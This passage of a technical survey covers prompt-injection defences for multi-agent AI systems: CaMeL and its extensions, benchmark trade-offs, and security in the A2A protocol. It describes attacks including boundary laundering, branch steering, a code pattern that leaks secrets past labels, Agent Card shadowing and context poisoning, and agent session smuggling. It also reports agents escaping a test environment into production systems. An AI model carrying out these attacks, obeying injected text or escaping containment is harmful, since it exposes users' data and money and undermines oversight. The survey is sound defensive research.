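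### Several compromised agents

APC's threat model assumes the attacker controls one agent in the chain. Muruaga argues that both theorems still hold within a session if the attacker controls several. The agents share one history, so if one hijacked agent opens a confidential file, the gateway will refuse to let another hijacked agent email it out.

That protection applies only within a session. Muruaga designed 24 attack variants for an adversary who knows the rules, and the gateway blocked all but one. The successful variant split the reading and the sending between two sessions, each with a clean history. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for such risks in advance by mapping which agents can influence each other and flagging those whose combined permissions would be dangerous.

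An operator who discovers a compromise must also decide what to do about agents further down the chain. If the orchestrator is hijacked, for example, the payer's credential may still be valid. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) argues for an explicit rule on whether the payer's authority should shrink at that point, even before anyone revokes the credential.

Keeping the history forever would close the gap between sessions, but an assistant that had once read a confidential file could never send outside email again. APC records only the types of action, so it cannot detect whether an email contains anything from the file. Detecting that requires tracking the data itself, as a system called CaMeL does.

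## CaMeL: keeping untrusted text away from the agent that plans

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced CaMeL in the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, building on a simpler pattern from 2023. CaMeL labels each piece of data with its source and who may see it. Its design assumes that an attacker may control any model that reads outside text.

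### Two models with different jobs

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and decides which tools to call, but never sees text from outside. The quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools. Between them is a controller, which is ordinary code that keeps the outside text in named variables. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the work goes like this:

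1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it and stores it as $VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

An instruction hidden in the email reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot carry it out. The privileged model receives the names of the variables but not their contents. Willison allows an exception only for answers that code can verify, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

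He also called his own solution "pretty bad", because he expected it to make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single programming mistake that let outside text through to the privileged model would undo the protection.

Even if nobody makes such a mistake, an attacker can still redirect the payment in the invoice example. The privileged model plans to find the invoice, extract the account number and pay. The quarantined model reads a forged invoice and returns the attacker's account number, and the controller sends the money there. The attack changes the data flow (the values that pass from one step to the next) but not the control flow (which tools the agent calls and in what order).

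### Running the plan through an interpreter

CaMeL's privileged model writes the whole plan as a program, in a restricted form of Python, before any tool runs. For the invoice, the program might be:

```python
email = find_email("latest invoice from the supplier")
bill = quarantined_llm("Extract the account and amount", email)
send_money(recipient=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

CaMeL's own interpreter runs this program and labels every value with its sources and its permitted readers. A value computed from other values inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter hands the call and the labels of its arguments to a policy, a Python function that allows or refuses it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, an extension of CaMeL, include a rule for payments under which neither the recipient nor the amount may come from an untrusted source. With that rule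 in force, the three lines would run as follows:

1. The email comes from an outside sender, so the interpreter labels it untrusted.
2. The quarantined model extracts an account number and an amount. Both inherit the email's label, whatever the model returned.
3. The policy sees that both arguments of send_money are untrusted and refuses the call.

Like Suresh and Gao's AGENTCAP, the policy stops the attacker but also refuses a genuine invoice. A plan that passes would take the account from the bank's list of saved payees and the amount from the user's request:

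```python
supplier = get_saved_payee("the supplier")
send_money(recipient=supplier.account, amount=480)
```

The email no longer has any influence on the payment. The user, however, has had to find the amount, which was the reader's job.

The reader labels protect confidential data in a similar way. A policy can block an email that contains anything the recipient isn't allowed to read. This is more precise than a rule based on session history. An assistant that has opened a confidential contract can still email an outsider about lunch, because nothing in that email came from the contract.

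### The price in completed tasks

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking part of the AgentDojo benchmark, which has 16 user tasks and nine attacks. They ran everything three times, with the policies off and then on. Some attacked runs did not finish, so the table counts only those that did.

| | Policies off | Policies on |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
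| Tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Successful attacks, GPT-5.2 | 1 of 240 | 0 of 231 |
| Successful attacks, MiMo-v2.5 | 4 of 382 | 0 of 357 |

Few attacks succeeded even without policies. In 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the attacker needs a tool call that the plan would not normally include, such as a payment during a task that only summarizes recent transactions. Fixing the plan in advance usually stops these attacks.

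In one odd exception, a task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop with an instruction for each tool, so only the policies prevented whoever wrote the file from choosing what the agent did.

Garby and colleagues have built a rival system, but researchers at Amazon found an even larger drop in completed tasks. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 cases in which the attacker tampers with the agent's existing task, for instance by changing the size of a refund, instead of giving it a new one. Averaged over five models, CaMeL cut successful attacks from 17.0% to 1.3%. It also cut the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 95.3% to 13.3%. The researchers had written the policies CaMeL used for the benchmark.

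Progent's model-written rules left attack success at 15.4%, because the tampered calls used tools that the task needed. A filter that removes suspicious text before the agent reads it cut attack success to 6.6%, and the agents completed 98.0% of tasks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on its own new cases. CaMeL allowed 2.5% of attacks and scored 27.5% on utility, while the PromptArmor filter allowed 7.5% and scored 90%.

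For low-stakes work, a filter looks like the better choice, but it has to detect each attack. In two of the models that Zhang and colleagues examined closely, the filter fully removed 78% to 85% of the texts that gave the agent a new objective, but only 26% to 34% of those that misstated a fact or the meaning of a figure. CaMeL's policy would block the payment in either case, because it doesn't depend on how the text is worded.

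### Protected agents that fail together

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that an attacker can hijack a multi-agent system even when each agent runs CaMeL separately. They asked an orchestrator to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, and hid an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address as well.

1. A database agent fetched the records. Its privileged model never saw them.
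2. The orchestrator had its quarantined model summarize the records. Its own privileged model didn't see them either.
3. The orchestrator's program inserted the summary into a sentence asking a notification agent to send it to Julie.
4. The notification agent took the whole sentence as its user's request. Its privileged model read the hidden instruction and wrote a plan with an extra step, which emailed the data to the outside address.

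Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted by crossing from one agent to another. They also prove that it can occur in any hierarchy of two or more agents in which at least one tool returns untrusted data. If the agent with that tool has a sub-agent, some user request will lead it to put the tool's output into the sub-agent's instructions. If it has a parent, it can return the output to the parent, which can then include it in its next instruction to that agent. The proof assumes only that users may ask for any such combination of steps.

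Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents two separate channels. In the invoice example, the first call below would be dangerous and the second safe:

```python
payer(message=f"Pay this invoice: {bill}")

payer(message="Pay the invoice in the variable 'bill'.",
      variables={"bill": bill})
```

The payer's privileged model reads only the message. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, so the orchestrator has to pass the invoice as a variable, which keeps the invoice's labels. The payer can then apply a policy that treats the account number as untrusted, even two agents away from the email it came from. The nested OAuth token in the IETF draft has no place for these labels.

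To test this, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among sub-agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL applied to each agent separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. The unprotected results varied widely by model. 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. These attacks are therefore too weak to show how much CaMeL helps the newest models, although a more determined attacker might well succeed more often.

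On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, applying CaMeL to each agent lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all of these tests without security policies because they thought any selection would be arbitrary. The results therefore cover attacks that hijack the plan but not attacks that forge an account number, and a system with policies would probably have more overhead. Multi-CaMeL also needs every agent to run the interpreter. An outside company's agent that didn't run it might obey text it found in the variables. Its reply would still reach the orchestrator only as untrusted data, but nothing would restrain what it did with its own tools.

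### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

A planner that never sees outside text has trouble with tasks whose next step depends on that text. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. It introduces 60 tasks that all require this, and in which outside text also contains helpful instructions, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. CaMeL completed far fewer of these tasks than an unprotected agent.

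Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, reply that planners can anticipate much of what an agent will meet. They studied agents that operate a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks, where almost every step depends on what is on the screen. Their privileged model writes a branch for each situation it can foresee, such as a pop-up or a browser that is already open. The resulting plans average 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and fewer than four branches for AgentDojo. An agent that follows them uses 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

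Foerster and colleagues report keeping up to 57% of the performance of frontier models when allowing five attempts per task. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed unprotected, the protected version completed 62 within five attempts and only 31 on the first. For an agent that pays invoices, the first attempt is what matters. Foerster and colleagues expect better planners to narrow the gap, and Peters-Gill and colleagues support this by measuring smaller losses with the strongest models. Shumailov, who helped design CaMeL, is an author of both papers and works for AI Sequrity Company.

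More branches also give an attacker more to exploit. In what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, the attacker leads the agent down a branch that the planner wrote for another purpose. For example, a plan may include a step to close any cookie notice. An advertiser designs a banner that looks like one, the quarantined model reports a cookie notice, and the agent clicks through to the advertiser's site. Using a second model to check the screen did not reliably prevent this.

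*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for the problem. Attacks succeeded in 87.8% of 74 configurations against the branching version of CaMeL, close to the 90.5% against an agent with no such protection. The paper's own system, COBRA, blocked every attack and kept 97% of normal task completion. Before the agent sees any page, COBRA fixes which sites, tools and values each branch may use, and ordinary code then checks the outgoing web requests. It checks requests rather than clicks because a click that closes a notice looks the same as one that confirms a transfer.

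If an account number is unconfirmed, COBRA asks the user for it during planning. It does not count repeated requests, so a plan allowed to pay the supplier once could pay twice unless something else counts them. The same team designed COBRA and this benchmark, but COBRA also blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks from four previously published benchmarks.

### Information that escapes the labels

An agent can also give away a secret through what it does, without putting the secret in any message. Suppose the user's bank balance is confidential. CaMeL will refuse to email a stranger from inside a branch that runs only when the balance is high, since the email alone would reveal that. Garby and colleagues found that a roundabout version gets past it. A program of the kind they describe looks like this:

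```python
tmp = True
rich = True
if account.balance > 10000:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email("stranger@example.com", "hello")
```

If the balance is high, `tmp` becomes false and the interpreter labels it secret. The next condition then fails, so the interpreter skips the line that would have changed `rich`. Because it updates labels only on lines it runs, `rich` keeps its public label and the email goes out. If the balance is low, no email goes out, so the stranger learns whether the balance is high by seeing whether a message arrives.

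An attacker cannot easily insert such code because the privileged model writes the plan before the system reads any hostile text, but a plan might contain the pattern by accident. Garby and colleagues also found a simpler fault in which placing an untrusted value inside longer text made it trusted. An account number could presumably lose its untrusted label that way.

CaMeL can also leak data when it retries a failed plan. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on secret data, so a program that keeps retrying could extract the whole secret one bit at a time.

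Peters-Gill and colleagues accept that multi-CaMeL inherits the problem with skipped branches and call for a stronger interpreter. Their version avoids the other leak by not retrying failed plans. Garby and colleagues designed a new language for agents and proved, using the proof checker Lean, that its labels catch information flows through skipped branches. The proof doesn't cover what an observer can infer when a program fails to finish, and it applies only where nobody has deliberately overridden a label.

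### Who writes the policies and who approves the exceptions

Someone has to decide which tool arguments need trusted values. CaMeL checks one call at a time, so it has no natural way to require, for example, that the agent close every incident ticket it opens. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, aims to support more expressive rules and catch violations earlier. It translates the plan into a model of all the paths the plan could take and checks the rules against that model before any tool runs. If it finds a violation, it describes the offending path to the privileged model, which can repair the plan. Because CaMeLoT simplifies loops, it sometimes rejects a safe plan. A language model can save effort by helping to draft the rules, but someone still has to check them.

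When a policy blocks something the user wants, the system can ask the user for approval. Willison predicted in 2023 that people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) supports his prediction. Of 290 reports about agents and files, 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session.

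Proponents usually reply that labels make most of those prompts unnecessary. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), a system that tracks data needs to ask a person only when an action would break a policy, and the planner can look for a route that avoids such actions. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell that tracks data, asked for approval 1.2 times on average before a refusal stopped an attack, compared with 3.5 times for a standard sandbox. But when the researchers denied all the remaining requests, completion of one group of tasks fell from 88.2% to 58.8%.

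Garby and colleagues let the privileged model grant some exceptions. It can mark a particular outside value as acceptable while it is planning, before it could have read anything hostile. With GPT-5.2, their agent completed 36 of the 48 banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL completed with its policies on. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

Both successful attacks involved the same task: the user asks the agent to read a file and pay whatever it specifies, and the attacker has replaced the file's contents. Without the exception, the agent refuses to pay, but it would also refuse to pay a genuine bill. Garby and colleagues note that the original CaMeL paper reports a similar success and treats it as outside the threat model. That is a defensible limit for a system that tracks where data comes from, but it means that a user who tells an agent to pay whatever the invoice specifies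 has authorized the forged one, unless someone checks the account number against a source the attacker cannot edit.

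## The A2A protocol: how agents identify each other and ask for authority

CaMeL can label an account number as untrusted only in systems that run its interpreter, and an outside company's agent may well not. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol for handing work to such an agent. It standardizes how two agents find each other, authenticate and exchange tasks, but lets each company decide what to allow.

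Google launched A2A in April 2025. The Linux Foundation has hosted it since that June, according to Tyk's *A2A protocol*. Version 1.0, the first stable release, came out in March 2026. In August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation and also hosts MCP. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organizations support the protocol and describes uses in production, such as Huawei's phone assistant passing long tasks to agents inside apps. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a directory run by APIs.io, lists 421 providers that publish an A2A description of an agent, but only 258 of them conform to version 1.0.0.

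### From discovery to result

Suppose the payer now belongs to an outside payments company. Under the A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the orchestrator could get the invoice paid as follows:

1. It fetches the payer's Agent Card, a JSON document that describes the agent, from a standard address on the company's website. It could also find the card in a catalogue, or an operator could supply it.
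2. It reads in the card which credentials the payer accepts, and obtains one by some means outside the protocol.
3. It sends a message asking the payer to pay the supplier 480 dollars, with the credential in a header of the web request.
4. The payer's server checks the credential and creates a task with its own identifier.
5. The orchestrator follows the task by polling the server, keeping a connection open or registering a web address for notifications.
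6. The payer marks the task as completed and returns its output, called an artifact, which might be a receipt.

A task can also end as failed, canceled or rejected, or pause while the payer waits for more information or for authorization.

A2A treats each agent as opaque, so the orchestrator sees none of the payer's prompts, plans or tools. This lets competitors cooperate without revealing how their agents work. But the orchestrator also can't tell whether the payer has an enforcement point, or whether an attacker controls its model. The receipt is only the payer's own account, so the orchestrator would have to ask the bank to confirm it.

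Each A2A message has a role field that identifies the sending side. Every message from the client carries the value ROLE_USER, even if the client is another agent. A developer who copies that label straight into the model's context presents the other agent's text to the model as a user's request. This is a poor default because, in experiments by Lupinacci and colleagues, models ran malware more often when the command came from a peer agent.

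### What an Agent Card contains

A shortened card for the payer might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Invoice Payer",
  "description": "Pays supplier invoices by bank transfer.",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "provider": {
    "organization": "Example Payments",
    "url": "https://payments.example"
  },
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0",
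    "url": "https://payments.example/a2a"
  }],
  "securitySchemes": {
    "login": {
      "openIdConnectSecurityScheme": {
        "openIdConnectUrl": "https://login.payments.example/config"
      }
    }
  },
  "skills": [{
    "id": "pay-invoice",
    "name": "Pay an invoice",
    "description": "Pays one invoice to a stated account.",
    "tags": ["payments"]
  }]
}
```

Every card must include a name, a description, a version, at least one address, the agent's technical capabilities, the formats it reads and writes, and its skills. The provider's name, the accepted credentials and any signatures are optional. A skill is mostly a description in ordinary language, which helps a client decide whether the agent suits a task. A company can also keep a fuller card for authenticated clients only.

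The company writes all of this about its own agent. Anyone can publish a card with the name Example Payments.

### Credentials in the request header

The card can require an API key, a bearer token, OAuth, an OpenID Connect login or a mutual TLS certificate. Red Hat (2025) explains that A2A treats agents as standard enterprise applications, so their identity is established through the web connection, not the content of their messages. Companies must not publish credentials in a card.

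Because A2A keeps credentials out of the messages, ordinary code can attach the header after the model has written the message, and the model never needs to see the token. This would satisfy the rule in the IETF draft that a model must have no access to its agent's credentials. However, A2A doesn't require sender-constrained tokens, and the examples in the *Specification* use bearer tokens, like those stolen from Salesloft Drift.

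Authentication also identifies the orchestrator, but not necessarily the person it serves. An OAuth token can name the user, but the two companies have to agree to use it that way. Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, moved three specialist agents out of their assistant and connected them through A2A. They report in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking a question, or enough information about sources for a second person to check the answer, though they would choose A2A again.

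Setting up credentials between companies also takes work. In *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity software for agents, says that somebody usually registers each agent with each partner's authorization server and manages a secret for it. AGNTCY presents the web-address method that MCP has adopted as a way to avoid this.

### Signing the card

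An attacker who gains control of a catalogue that stores copies of Agent Cards could change the address in the payer's card from payments.example to attacker.example. The orchestrator would then send the invoice to the attacker, perhaps with a token. Encryption would not reveal the switch, because the attacker can hold a valid certificate for attacker.example.

The payments company can guard against this by signing the card:

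1. It leaves out the signatures field, since a signature cannot cover itself, and removes certain fields that contain only default values.
2. It converts the rest to canonical JSON under the standard RFC 8785. This puts the fields in a fixed order, removes unnecessary spaces, and writes numbers and text in one fixed way.
3. It writes a header that names the signing algorithm and the key. The header may also give a web address for the public key.
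4. It encodes the header and the canonical card, joins them with a full stop, and signs the result with its private key. The format for this is JSON Web Signature (JWS).
5. It adds the header and the signature to the card.

The second step matters because two programs can write the same card with its fields in different orders. The bytes would then differ, and the signature check would fail.

When the orchestrator receives the altered card, it removes the signatures field, puts the rest in canonical form and checks the signature with the company's public key. The relevant part of the text has changed:

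```
Signed:   "url":"https://payments.example/a2a"
Received: "url":"https://attacker.example/a2a"
```

The signature doesn't match the received text, so the orchestrator rejects the card.

Developers don't have to write the code for signing and checking cards themselves. The project's Python and JavaScript kits both contain functions for it, as Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for the Agentic AI Foundation. The Python checker raises an error if a signature is missing or invalid, but only if the developer calls it.

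### What a valid signature leaves open

The *Specification* allows companies to sign their cards and recommends that clients check at least one signature before trusting a card, but it requires neither. An attacker who can alter the address in a card can also delete the signature, so signing protects only clients that reject unsigned cards.

The client also needs a reliable source for the public key. Our attacker could change the address, sign the altered card with a new key, and point the header to the matching public key on attacker.example. A client that fetches the key from whatever address the header gives will find the signature valid. The *Specification* also allows clients to use a store of keys they already trust. The documentation for AG2, an agent framework, gives an example in which the checking function always uses one fixed public key and ignores the address in the header. This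 protects against the substitution, but somebody has to obtain each company's key in advance.

Old cards are another weakness. The required header fields do not include a date, so a signature stays valid for as long as the client accepts the key. If the payments company moved to a new domain and let the old one lapse, an attacker could buy the old domain and circulate the old card with its genuine signature.

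Even with the right key and a current card, the signature shows only that the key's holder published this description. The Agentic AI Foundation presents signed cards as a means of "cryptographic identity verification", which overstates what they prove. Ghumare more carefully separates the card's integrity from the decision to delegate work to the key's holder. A dishonest company can sign an accurate card, and an attacker can take control of an honest company's agent after the company has signed its card. The signature covers only the card, not the messages the agent sends later, so it remains valid while the attacker writes the agent's answers.

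### Who may see or cancel a task

Once the payer has created a task, its server must check the caller's authority on every operation, including reading, listing and canceling tasks. The check must come before any database query that could reveal whether a task exists. It stops another customer who has learned the identifier of the 480-dollar payment from reading the receipt or canceling the payment. The server should also return the same error whether a task doesn't exist or belongs to somebody else. Otherwise, as Ghumare points out, an attacker could find real tasks by trying identifiers and comparing the errors.

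This is complete mediation applied to tasks, but A2A lets each agent's operator decide how to separate them, such as by user, project or company. If the payer separates tasks only by company, and the orchestrator uses one credential for all of its company's employees, an attacker who controls the orchestrator can read every employee's receipts even though every check works correctly.

Developers have also had to build much of this themselves. The project's Java kit had no standard interface for checking each user's access to tasks until version 1.1.0. WildFly's *A2A Jakarta 1.0.0.CR2 is released!* (2026) announced the interface as that version's main feature in June, three months after A2A 1.0.

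### Asking for authority in the middle of a task

An agent may discover halfway through a task that it needs a credential or a person's approval. A2A has a task state for this, TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED. Suppose the orchestrator asks a bookkeeping firm's agent to settle the invoice, and the bookkeeper asks the payer to send the money:

1. The payer determines that the payment needs the user's approval. It moves its task to the authorization state, with a message explaining what it needs.
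2. The bookkeeper cannot give that approval. It moves its own task, the one it is doing for the orchestrator, to the same state and passes on the explanation.
3. The orchestrator shows the request to the user.
4. The user approves the payment on the payments company's website, and the company gives the resulting credential directly to the payer.
5. The payer continues with the payment, without needing another message from the bookkeeper.

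The request passes up the chain to the user, but the *Specification* requires agents to arrange a separate route for the credential unless they have agreed on another method. If the user sent the credential back through the orchestrator and the bookkeeper, both could read it. If it were a bearer token, a compromised bookkeeper could then use the user's approval for a payment of its own. For credentials that do pass through the chain, the *Specification* recommends encrypting them for the agent that asked and binding them to that agent.

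The explanation still passes through every agent, though, so a compromised one could change it. If the payer asks for approval of a $4,800 payment to a stranger, the bookkeeper could tell the orchestrator that the payment is $480 to the supplier. The user would then approve a different payment from the one they had read about. The payments company can prevent this by showing the amount and the payee on its own approval page, where the bookkeeper cannot change them. A compromised bookkeeper could also invent a request and include a link to a false login page, so the user needs a reliable way to reach the real one.

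### The meaning of an approval

A2A standardizes the request for authority, but not the grant. The working draft of the *Specification*, in a passage AGNTCY quotes, leaves the grant's scope, format, period of validity and revocation to the agent's developer, the credential's issuer, or an extension to the protocol. An agent must not treat the change in a task's state as permission for anything. It also must not assume that a credential covers later messages in the same task, unless the developer, issuer or extension has defined it that way.

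In the invoice example, A2A does not specify whether the user's click on "approve" covers one payment of 480 dollars or every payment the bookkeeper requests this month. If the user cancels the task, the protocol does not require the credential to stop working. It also has no standard way to tie the credential to the task's identifier, so the payer might use it in a different task for the same user.

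The draft's prohibitions restrain honest developers but do little against a payer that an attacker controls. If the bank accepts the credential for a second payment, the attacker can make one. A credential that uses the terms of OAuth's Rich Authorization Requests would prevent that if both companies support them.

A2A messages also have no field for the skill the client wants to use. The payer's card may list one skill for showing unpaid invoices and another for paying them, each with its own required permissions, but requests for both arrive as free text through the same operation, so the payer has to work out which skill the client means. If a model does this, an attacker who can influence the text can influence the choice. Ordinary code at the boundary between the two companies can check who is calling, but it has no named action to compare with a list of permitted ones.

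AGNTCY considers these omissions deliberate, and they are defensible. Hospitals and banks already grant authority through different systems, and a protocol that imposed one system might have attracted fewer than 150 organizations. But two companies may fill the gaps in incompatible ways. A payer could then receive an approval that is clear to the issuer and have no standard way to interpret it.

### AGNTCY's task-based access control

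A2A lets developers add features through extensions. An agent lists the extensions it supports in its card, and a client activates one with a header and puts the additional data in the message. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) grew out of this mechanism, according to Google Open Source Blog's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). AGNTCY wants to use an extension for part of the missing authorization system, and already offers software for other parts:

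| Function | Status |
|---|---|
| Verify who published an agent's description | Available |
| Allow or deny each tool call by the tool's name | Available |
| Pause a tool call until a person approves it | Available |
| State in an A2A message which action the client wants | Proposed |
| Turn a paused tool call into an A2A authorization request | Proposed |
| Issue a credential for one action in one task | Proposed |

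The first function relies on an Agent Badge, a signed credential that can contain an agent's whole A2A card. The badge adds an identifier, which the agent's company can derive from its existing login system, and a published record of that identifier's keys. That record gives a client a better source for the key than an address in the card. AGNTCY acknowledges that whether to trust a badge's issuer is a separate question.

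AGNTCY calls the tool rules task-based access control. An administrator lists the tools that a calling agent may use, such as gmail_find_email, and marks some as needing approval. Code evaluates the rules at each call, so a change can take effect on the next call without waiting for a token to expire. Despite the name, the available version attaches these rules to an agent, not a task, so a payer with permission to use a payment tool has it for every task.

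This limits a compromised agent to the tools on its list. But a tool's name, like an action type in APC, is the same whether the payment goes to the supplier or the attacker. The approval notice may not help, because AGNTCY describes it as showing the calling agent, the agent it is calling and the tool. Unless the notice also shows the amount and the account, the person approving a payment for a forged invoice will see nothing wrong.

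AGNTCY illustrates the proposed parts with an engineer who asks an orchestrator to find out why an online checkout has slowed down, and to fix it if that is safe. The orchestrator gives the job to a specialist agent:

1. In its message, the orchestrator declares the skill it wants and the actions and resources it expects the job to involve.
2. The specialist reads logs and monitoring data, which its tool rules allow.
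3. It concludes that restarting a payment service would fix the problem. The restart needs approval, so its A2A task pauses and the request climbs to the engineer.
4. The engineer approves. The issuer creates a short-lived credential for restarting that one service, tied to the specialist's key and to the task.
5. The server that controls the service checks the credential and performs the restart.

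At present, the orchestrator's message in the first step is only text, and enforcement happens only at the servers that hold the tools, not on the A2A connection between the two agents. If the message declared an action, the specialist's server could refuse an unsuitable request when it arrives, and the approval in the fourth step could be compared with that action.

The declaration comes from the client, which may itself be compromised, so AGNTCY proposes that a declaration can only reduce the client's existing permissions. If it could add permissions, an attacker could declare any they wanted. The specialist must also check that its work stays within the declaration. This check restrains a compromised specialist only if ordinary code performs it.

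The credential in the fourth step would limit a compromised agent the most. An attacker who controlled the specialist's model could only restart one service, which the engineer had approved, and the permission would end with the task. A credential for a payment would also need to include the amount and the account, but AGNTCY's example has no fields for these. The credential also can't enforce the engineer's condition that a fix be safe because, as AGNTCY acknowledges, a server cannot check an objective written in free text.

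AGNTCY supports its case with an incident from an OpenAI security evaluation. Agents assigned to solve a security benchmark broke out of their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AGNTCY blames the incident on tying authority to an agent instead of a task. That explains only part of what happened, since a narrower credential would not have closed the flaw, though it might have limited what the agents could reach afterwards.

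### The OID4VP extension

Some approvals depend on facts that neither agent can vouch for, such as whether the person approving a payment is the company's treasurer. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) argues that OAuth and API keys do not let agents easily prove qualifications or regulatory status that an independent body has certified. It recommends verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that a recipient can check with the issuer's public key.

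The A2A project's experimental *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* lets an agent that needs authorization in the middle of a task use OpenID for Verifiable Presentations (OID4VP), an existing standard for requesting digital credentials. Under that standard, the payer could ask for proof of the treasurer's position and include a fresh random number in its request. The treasurer's digital wallet would return the company's signed statement and a signature over the random number made with the treasurer's own key. Someone who had copied an earlier reply could not reuse it, because the new request would contain a different number.

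The extension's format may still change, and the extension addresses a narrower problem than AGNTCY's proposed credential. A bank with proof that the treasurer approved something still doesn't know how much the payer may send, unless the approval states the amount and the bank checks it.

### Copied cards and hostile text

A malicious agent can exploit the process before any task begins. Ghumare describes two attacks on Agent Cards and credits the security company Palo Alto Networks for both. In shadowing, the attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only its address. In context poisoning, the attacker puts instructions for the client's model into the card's descriptions or example requests.

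The altered catalogue entry for the payer was a case of shadowing, which signing stops if the client already has the payments company's key. But if the client is searching a catalogue for a company it has never dealt with, the attacker can sign the copied card with their own key, and the client has no earlier key to compare it with. A2A has no standard registry of agents, so the client then depends on how carefully the catalogue's operator checks its entries.

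Context poisoning works because a model often reads the cards to choose an agent. A card's description could tell the model to send that agent every invoice and include the user's full payment history. Signing prevents anyone else from inserting that instruction into an honest company's card, but it doesn't help if the company that signed the card wrote the instruction. Operators can reduce the risk by having code choose agents from an approved list, or by having a model with no tools read the descriptions, as in Willison's design with two models.

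Clients can be malicious too. A client that registers an address for notifications chooses where the payer's server sends web requests. An attacker could register an address inside the payments company's network, which outsiders cannot normally reach. The *Specification* recommends, but does not require, that servers reject private addresses. This attack exploits the server's position in the network, so it would work even if no model were involved.

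### Agent session smuggling

Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack that starts after the agents have connected. Its 2025 article *When AI Agents Go Rogue* calls the method agent session smuggling. The researchers built two agents with Google's development kit and connected them through A2A. One was a financial assistant that served the user and had a tool for buying shares. The other was a malicious research assistant that supplied market news.

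1. The user asked the financial assistant for news, and it passed the request to the research assistant.
2. Before answering, the research assistant asked a series of questions that looked like ordinary requests for clarification.
3. The financial assistant answered them. In doing so, it revealed its conversation with the user, its system instructions and the details of its tools.
4. The research assistant then supplied the news, and the user received a normal answer.

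In a second demonstration, the research assistant used the same kind of exchange to make the financial assistant buy shares the user had not asked for. The extra messages passed between the agents, so a user who saw only the final answer would not have noticed them.

The attack uses A2A's option to pause a task and ask for more information, so it does not depend on a flaw in the protocol. A travel agent would need this option if a user asked for a flight without naming a destination. A malicious agent can use it to try several approaches and adapt to each reply, an advantage over an attacker who has hidden one fixed instruction in a document. Both demonstrations used agents that the researchers had built, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed against a well-defended product.

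Signing would not have stopped either demonstration, because the research assistant did not need to impersonate another agent. Unit 42's recommended precautions include signed cards, checks that a conversation stays on its original subject, and a separate confirmation from the user before sensitive actions. The confirmation would have stopped the share purchase if ordinary code had required it. It would not have protected the conversation history, because the financial assistant disclosed that in its messages without calling a sensitive tool. Keeping the history private requires checking what the assistant sends to its peer, for example with CaMeL's reader labels.

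### Keeping sensitive data away from the agents

Louck, Stulman and Dvir considered a related danger in *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025), where the data includes payment details and identity documents. Their example is a user who asks agents to book a holiday, which means that several companies' agents may handle the same card number. They propose seven changes:

- tokens that expire quickly
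- strong authentication of the customer
- narrower permissions
- explicit consent before agents share sensitive data
- direct transfer of that data from the user to the service that needs it
- a single approval that can cover several related transactions
- compliance with payment industry standards

Direct transfer protects best against a compromised agent. If the user gives the card number directly to the airline, an attacker who takes over the booking agent cannot steal the number from it, even with all of the agent's keys. In-task authorization in A2A 1.0 applies the same principle to credentials, which bypass the chain of agents. The protocol still has no standard limits on how long those credentials last or what they permit, so the proposals for shorter-lived tokens and narrower permissions remain relevant.

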